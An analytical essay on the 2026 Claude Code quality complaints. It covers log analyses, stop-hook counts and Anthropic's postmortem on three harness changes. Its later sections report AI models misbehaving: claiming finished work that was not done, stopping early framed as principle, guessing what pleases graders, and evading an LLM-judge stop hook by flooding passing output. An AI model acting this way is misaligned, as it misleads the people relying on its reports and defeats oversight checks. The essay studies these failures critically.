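
On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, filed an issue (a public bug report) on Claude Code's GitHub page. In the title, she called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, the issue drew more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments within days.

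*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives the full analysis of 234,760 tool calls, taken from 6,852 of the session files in which Claude Code records its work. The sessions ran from 30 January to 1 April and involved systems programming, such as drivers for graphics chips. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models people were complaining about, wrote the text from benvanik's logs.

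| | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Times the user interrupted, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it can easily break the code around the edit. In these sessions, Claude Code sometimes inserted new code between a function and the comment that explained it, or duplicated logic already in the file. It also rewrote whole files more often. Many GPT-4 users had asked for whole files in 2023, but benvanik counted this as a fault because it is less precise than a small edit.

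The comparison has a weak baseline, though. The 72 unread edits in the first period were 6.2% of the total, so the model made about 1,160 edits in those two weeks, compared with roughly 14,900 in the 16 days from 8 March. In February benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. By early March there were five to ten or more sessions at a time across ten projects, and Claude Code made 80 times as many requests to the model in March as in February.

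About a quarter of the March requests came from subagents, which are agents started by another agent, for example to do research. If one agent reads the files and another makes the edits, the second may look careless when it isn't, so some of the fall in reading may reflect a new way of working. The interruptions are harder to explain this way, because someone watching ten sessions has less time to interrupt each one.

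### What the stop hook counted

An agent that reads fewer files may still finish its work. The closest thing to a measure of unfinished work came from a stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to finish. This one searched the agent's closing message for more than 30 phrases and sent the agent back to work if it found one. benvanik reports 173 detections in the 17 days after 8 March, about ten a day, and none before.

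| Type of message | Detections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility for a fault | 73 | "not caused by my changes" |
| Asking permission to carry on | 40 | "should I continue?" |
| Stopping early | 18 | "good stopping point" |
| Calling a fault a known limitation | 14 | "future work" |
| Blaming the length of the session | 4 | "continue in a new session" |

These add up to 149, which leaves 24 of the 173 detections without a type. The daily counts add up to 176. The errors are small, but they suggest that nobody checked the model's arithmetic.

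Only the requests for permission, the early stops and the excuses about length, 62 of the 149 in total, were clearly about stopping. The largest group is more doubtful, because an agent that fixes a login bug and mentions that an unrelated test was already failing may have done everything the user asked. Under benvanik's rules, all tests in the project were supposed to pass before the agent started, so the script treated any failure as the agent's fault.

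Matching phrases is also crude. A remark that a function is "getting long" would trigger the script. But the script checked for denials of responsibility first and reported only the first phrase it matched. A message that denied responsibility and also proposed to stop would have counted only as a denial, so the table may understate early stopping.

The hook almost certainly did not exist for most of the time before 8 March, so the earlier zero means that nobody was counting. benvanik gives no installation date, but writes that the hook was "unnecessary" in the good period and that each phrase was added after a specific incident. If benvanik was still adding phrases after 8 March, the count could also have risen without any change in the model.

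Other figures in the analysis show that the behaviour wasn't new. benvanik corrected the model for dodging responsibility six times before 8 March and 13 times afterwards. The word "lazy" appeared 0.07 times per 1,000 words in 318,515 words of earlier prompts, or about 22 times. Running the script over the closing messages in the February session files would be an easy way to get a fair before-and-after count.

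### Hidden reasoning and the decline in February

benvanik blamed a reduction in the model's reasoning, the text it writes for itself before it acts. Between 5 and 12 March, the session files went from showing nearly all of this text to showing none. To many users it looked as if Anthropic had cut the reasoning and then hidden the evidence.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that the change only hid the reasoning from view and did not reduce it.

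benvanik's own data support that reply. Each block of reasoning comes with a signature, a string of characters that remained visible after the reasoning disappeared. In 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the length of the signature tracked the length of the reasoning closely (a correlation of 0.971), so it can serve as an estimate. The median block was about 2,200 characters long up to 8 February, 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After Anthropic had hidden everything, it was about 600. The reasoning had shrunk by two-thirds while users could still read it, and hiding it made no clear difference.

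The fall in February is still unexplained. Claude also read fewer files per edit over the same period, down from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month, so the early figures may partly come from a different model. A newer model might also need less reasoning to do equally good work, although benvanik thought the work had got worse.

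Some people suspected Anthropic of rationing reasoning at busy times, but after 8 March the median estimate of reasoning length was higher during American working hours (589 characters) than off-peak (485). benvanik still inferred rationing because the figures now varied more from hour to hour, though the figure for the most extreme hour was based on only 13 blocks.

Anthropic had a motive to economise. benvanik paid $400 for subscriptions in March and estimated that the same use would have cost $42,121 at Amazon's prices for Claude. On 14 April Fortune (2026) reported that heavy users were complaining that Claude ignored instructions and took inappropriate shortcuts, and that people online were speculating about Anthropic's motives and whether it could serve all its new customers.

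### Three changes to Claude Code

In a postmortem published on 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products. It said that the API was unaffected and that it never deliberately makes its models worse.

| Change | In force (2026) | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March–7 April | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
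| Deletion of old reasoning | 26 March–10 April | Cheaper, faster return to an idle session | A bug kept deleting reasoning, so the model seemed forgetful |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16–20 April | Less wordy replies | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

**The effort setting**, which Claude Code sends to the model with each request, controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic set it to high for Opus 4.6 at launch in February, and some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Long reasoning also used up their allowance faster. In Anthropic's tests, the model was only slightly less intelligent at medium effort and much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made medium the default.

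A setting that slightly lowers test scores can make errors much more likely on a long job. If accuracy per step fell from 99.5% to 99%, the chance of completing a 50-step job without an error would fall from 78% to 61%. People who gave Claude Code long jobs could therefore have good reason to complain about a setting that looked nearly harmless in tests.

**The deletion bug** affected people who left a session idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning with every request, so that its reasons for earlier edits remain available. It also uses a cache, a temporary store that makes resending the same text much cheaper. The cache expires after an hour without activity, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, to avoid the cost of processing it again.

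The program instead deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn. Suppose a user returns from a long lunch and asks Claude Code to speed up a report. The model works out that it must not change a shared date function because the payroll system depends on it. A few requests later, that reasoning is gone. The model still has a record of which files it edited but not of why it avoided the date function, so it may now pick that function as the obvious thing to change.

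Deleting text also made the cache useless, because the conversation no longer matched the stored copy. At the prices benvanik used, reading 100,000 tokens costs $0.15 from the cache and $1.50 without it. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Anthropic introduced **the word limits** with Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to write a lot. The system prompt limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the limits in place, so Anthropic removed the limits.

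Anthropic didn't say whether the 3% drop was in percentage points or how many tests it had run. If it ran dozens, one score could easily have dropped by chance, but a drop in both models makes that less likely. A word limit could also plausibly lower scores. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, and a model with only 25 words between steps has little room to write out a plan. Something similar happened in 2024, when an Aider user told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be brief and it left out one of two requested settings.

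Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the fault lay in the harness, not the models. In July 2023, he had been much more sceptical of the complaints about GPT-4.

The three changes don't account for everything in Laurenzo's issue, and none of them can explain what it reports for February. The hook's counts end on 25 March, the day before Anthropic introduced the bug, so only the lower effort setting could have contributed to them, and only if benvanik's sessions used the default. The bug better fits the last days of the data, from 24 March to 1 April, when benvanik interrupted the model 11.4 times per 1,000 tool calls, about twice the rate of the previous two weeks.

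The postmortem also contains little about unfinished work specifically. It describes a tool that seemed forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. A model that reasons less might well stop sooner, but Anthropic gave no count of early stops before or after any of the changes.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

Anthropic's tests had detected a small loss from medium effort. The company accepted it in exchange for speed and later called this "the wrong tradeoff". The tests missed the other two problems.

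The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, which short tests rarely include. An internal experiment that affected how messages queued and a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning then hid the bug from the people looking for it. The display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

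Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic had tested the word limits for several weeks, but with a set of evaluations that was too narrow to show the harm.

Each of the three changes affected different users on different dates, so the complaints seemed to describe a vague general decline, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual grumbling. The complaints continued between 10 and 16 April, when none of the changes was in force. Some of those users may not have installed the fix, and others may have been describing the previous weeks.

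These faults were in the product around the model, so a benchmark such as Aider's, which calls a model through the API, would have shown no decline. In 2023, such tests were the best way to find out whether GPT-4 itself had changed.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. It also said it would run a broad set of tests on every model for each change to the system prompt, and release risky changes gradually.

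### Users pushed in both directions

Anthropic lowered the effort setting partly because users had complained about slow replies, then raised it again because of complaints about poor ones. Both complaints were reasonable, since a two-minute wait is a nuisance for a user renaming a variable, but someone rebuilding a graphics driver would gladly wait longer for code that works.

Anthropic first tried to satisfy both groups by letting users choose the effort level. It added a startup notice and an effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword for requesting more reasoning. Anthropic reports that most users stayed on medium effort anyway.

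Most people left the effort setting at medium. They may have been happy with it, ignored the notice, or blamed the model without thinking of the setting. Usage data can't separate these explanations, and a company that looked only at that data would probably have kept medium as the default. Anthropic sided with the people who complained. It restored high effort as the default on 7 April and set a higher default, "xhigh", for Opus 4.7.

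This was selection, though of a product setting rather than a model. Anthropic had two versions of Claude Code that differed in effort and kept one because users said they preferred it, and that preference carried over to the next model's default. The record of this choice is much clearer than anything OpenAI published in 2024. Fixing the deletion bug was an ordinary repair, because there was no competing version to choose from.

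The decision came five days after Laurenzo's issue, which may have contributed to it. Anthropic mentioned only feedback from "more customers", but it thanked people who had sent reports from inside Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

By 2026 customers could also switch to competing products. On 24 April Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. No figures show how many left, or whether the cancellations influenced Anthropic more than the complaints did.

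In May, when it launched Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic also let users of its chat website, claude.ai, control how much effort the model puts into a task. The company therefore doesn't have to choose one setting for everybody, but the default still matters because most people keep it.

### How the two episodes compare

| | GPT-4 Turbo, 2023–2024 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' best evidence | A few repeated requests and Aider's 89 refactoring tasks | Logs of 6,852 sessions |
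| Time to the first fix | 80 days from the model's launch | 34 days from the first change |
| Cause the company gave | None | Three product changes, with dates |
| What the company changed | A new snapshot | The default effort, program code and the system prompt |
| The company's measurement of the problem | None published | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Laurenzo supplied far more data than anyone had in 2023, but it came from a less controlled comparison. Paul Gauthier gave GPT-4 Turbo the same 89 tasks in two formats, so the tasks could not explain the difference in its results. The logs are good evidence that something went wrong for one very demanding user, but much weaker evidence about the cause, because benvanik's projects, number of sessions and possibly model all changed within two months. benvanik blamed shallower reasoning, and Anthropic did lower the default effort on 4 March,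 but most of the fall in reasoning came in February, before any of the changes Anthropic described.

The logs were still useful because Anthropic could check their dates, settings and tool calls against its own records, which it could hardly do with a screenshot of a list that stopped at week three.

Both companies were slow. Anthropic began investigating in early March but did not explain all three changes until 23 April, 50 days after the first. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints about a month after GPT-4 Turbo's launch and released the January snapshot seven weeks later. OpenAI had the harder job if the fault was in the model's weights, since a company can restore a default setting in a day, while a new snapshot needs training and testing. In that case, it was also somewhat easier for Anthropic to be open, because publishing the history of a bug is easier than explaining why a training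 run produced a model that leaves things out. OpenAI may not have known why.

Outsiders can't inspect the code or repeat the tests behind Anthropic's account. But the account gives dates, version numbers and the exact wording of the faulty instruction, which users can compare with their logs. OpenAI's announcement that its January model was "intended to reduce" laziness included no details that users could check this way.

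### Unfinished work after April

Complaints about early stopping continued with the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. In the model's system card, which reports Anthropic's tests of it, the company lists "early stopping" among the themes in feedback from people who tried the model before launch. The model often paused to ask needless questions and had a strange habit of telling users to go to bed. Anthropic wrote that none of this feedback was completely new compared with past models.

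Anthropic also published some of the most direct measurements of laziness that any developer has released. In one test, researchers wrote small, deliberately misleading programs and asked the model what value each program would use. In one program, for example, a function silently capped a number passed to it from elsewhere in the code. To answer correctly, the model had to follow the number through several files instead of guessing from the variable names. Anthropic called the failure to do this "lazy investigation". Opus 4.7 answered incorrectly 25% of the time, and Opus 4.8 never did.

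Another test measured whether models report unfinished work honestly. Researchers gave each model the record of a coding session that had partly failed, for example, because some tests didn't pass or a requested feature was missing, and asked it to summarise what it had done. Opus 4.8 left out important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and more capable model. (Anthropic calls this a fivefold drop, but by its own figures the drop is more than sevenfold.) A model that stopped early every time could still get a perfect score by saying so.

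Anthropic describes these as "toy" tests and warns that they are too short to predict behaviour in long sessions, where it thinks such failures are most likely.

Long sessions did produce them. *The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* (2026) reproduces two conversations from the same system card. In one, a user wanted to check that a program calculated bills correctly, which meant running a scan and then comparing the amounts. After more than a thousand turns, many of them spent getting the scan to run, Opus 4.8 reported that the scan was done and asked if there was anything else, though it had not compared the amounts. In the other, which ran for three days, the user had asked the model to watch a set of automated tests until they passed. The model kept reporting that it was watching them, and the user had to ask directly before it admitted that it had stopped.

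*The More Honest AI Gets* argues that training had moved laziness to places where tests can't detect it. Anthropic's findings make this a reasonable worry. In roughly one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 tried to guess what would please a grader, even where that differed from what the task required. Anthropic called the growth of such guessing the most concerning trend of the model's training. But Anthropic also found fewer misleading claims of success than in earlier models, and two conversations are too few to show that early stopping became more common in long sessions. That would require counting unfinished long tasks across several successive models.

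When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to review a draft of this part of the system card, the model pointed to a pattern that Anthropic's staff had discussed internally: Opus 4.8 would stop early and present the stop as a matter of principle. There was some evidence from its internal activity that it recognized that it was taking a shortcut. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable but published no figure for how often this happened.

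A model pressed to keep working until it passes a check can try to evade the check instead of finishing the task. Anthropic's monitoring found a case in which Opus 4.8 was working under a stop hook that used another model as a judge. The judge read the last 400 kilobytes of the record and sent Opus 4.8 back to work if it saw failing tests. Opus 4.8 read the hook's script and decided that the judge was wrong about some of the tests. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and printed large amounts of passing output to push the earlier failures out of the part the judge could see. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare.

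The problem persisted six months later. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, has a section called "Finish the whole task" for turns that end before the work is done. The guide also covers coding agents that repeat existing code instead of merging it, the fault that SlopCodeBench had measured in older models.

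*Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 29 November 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 had quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests, according to Anthropic's system card. This is the most recent figure and the worst. At the time, Anthropic was denying that it trains Claude to sabotage users' work. The figure is not evidence of sabotage, since a model can stop early without intending harm. It may not all be laziness either, because some of the experiments may have been impossible with the tools the model had. An earlier model's rate on the same tests would show whether the problem is getting better or worse.
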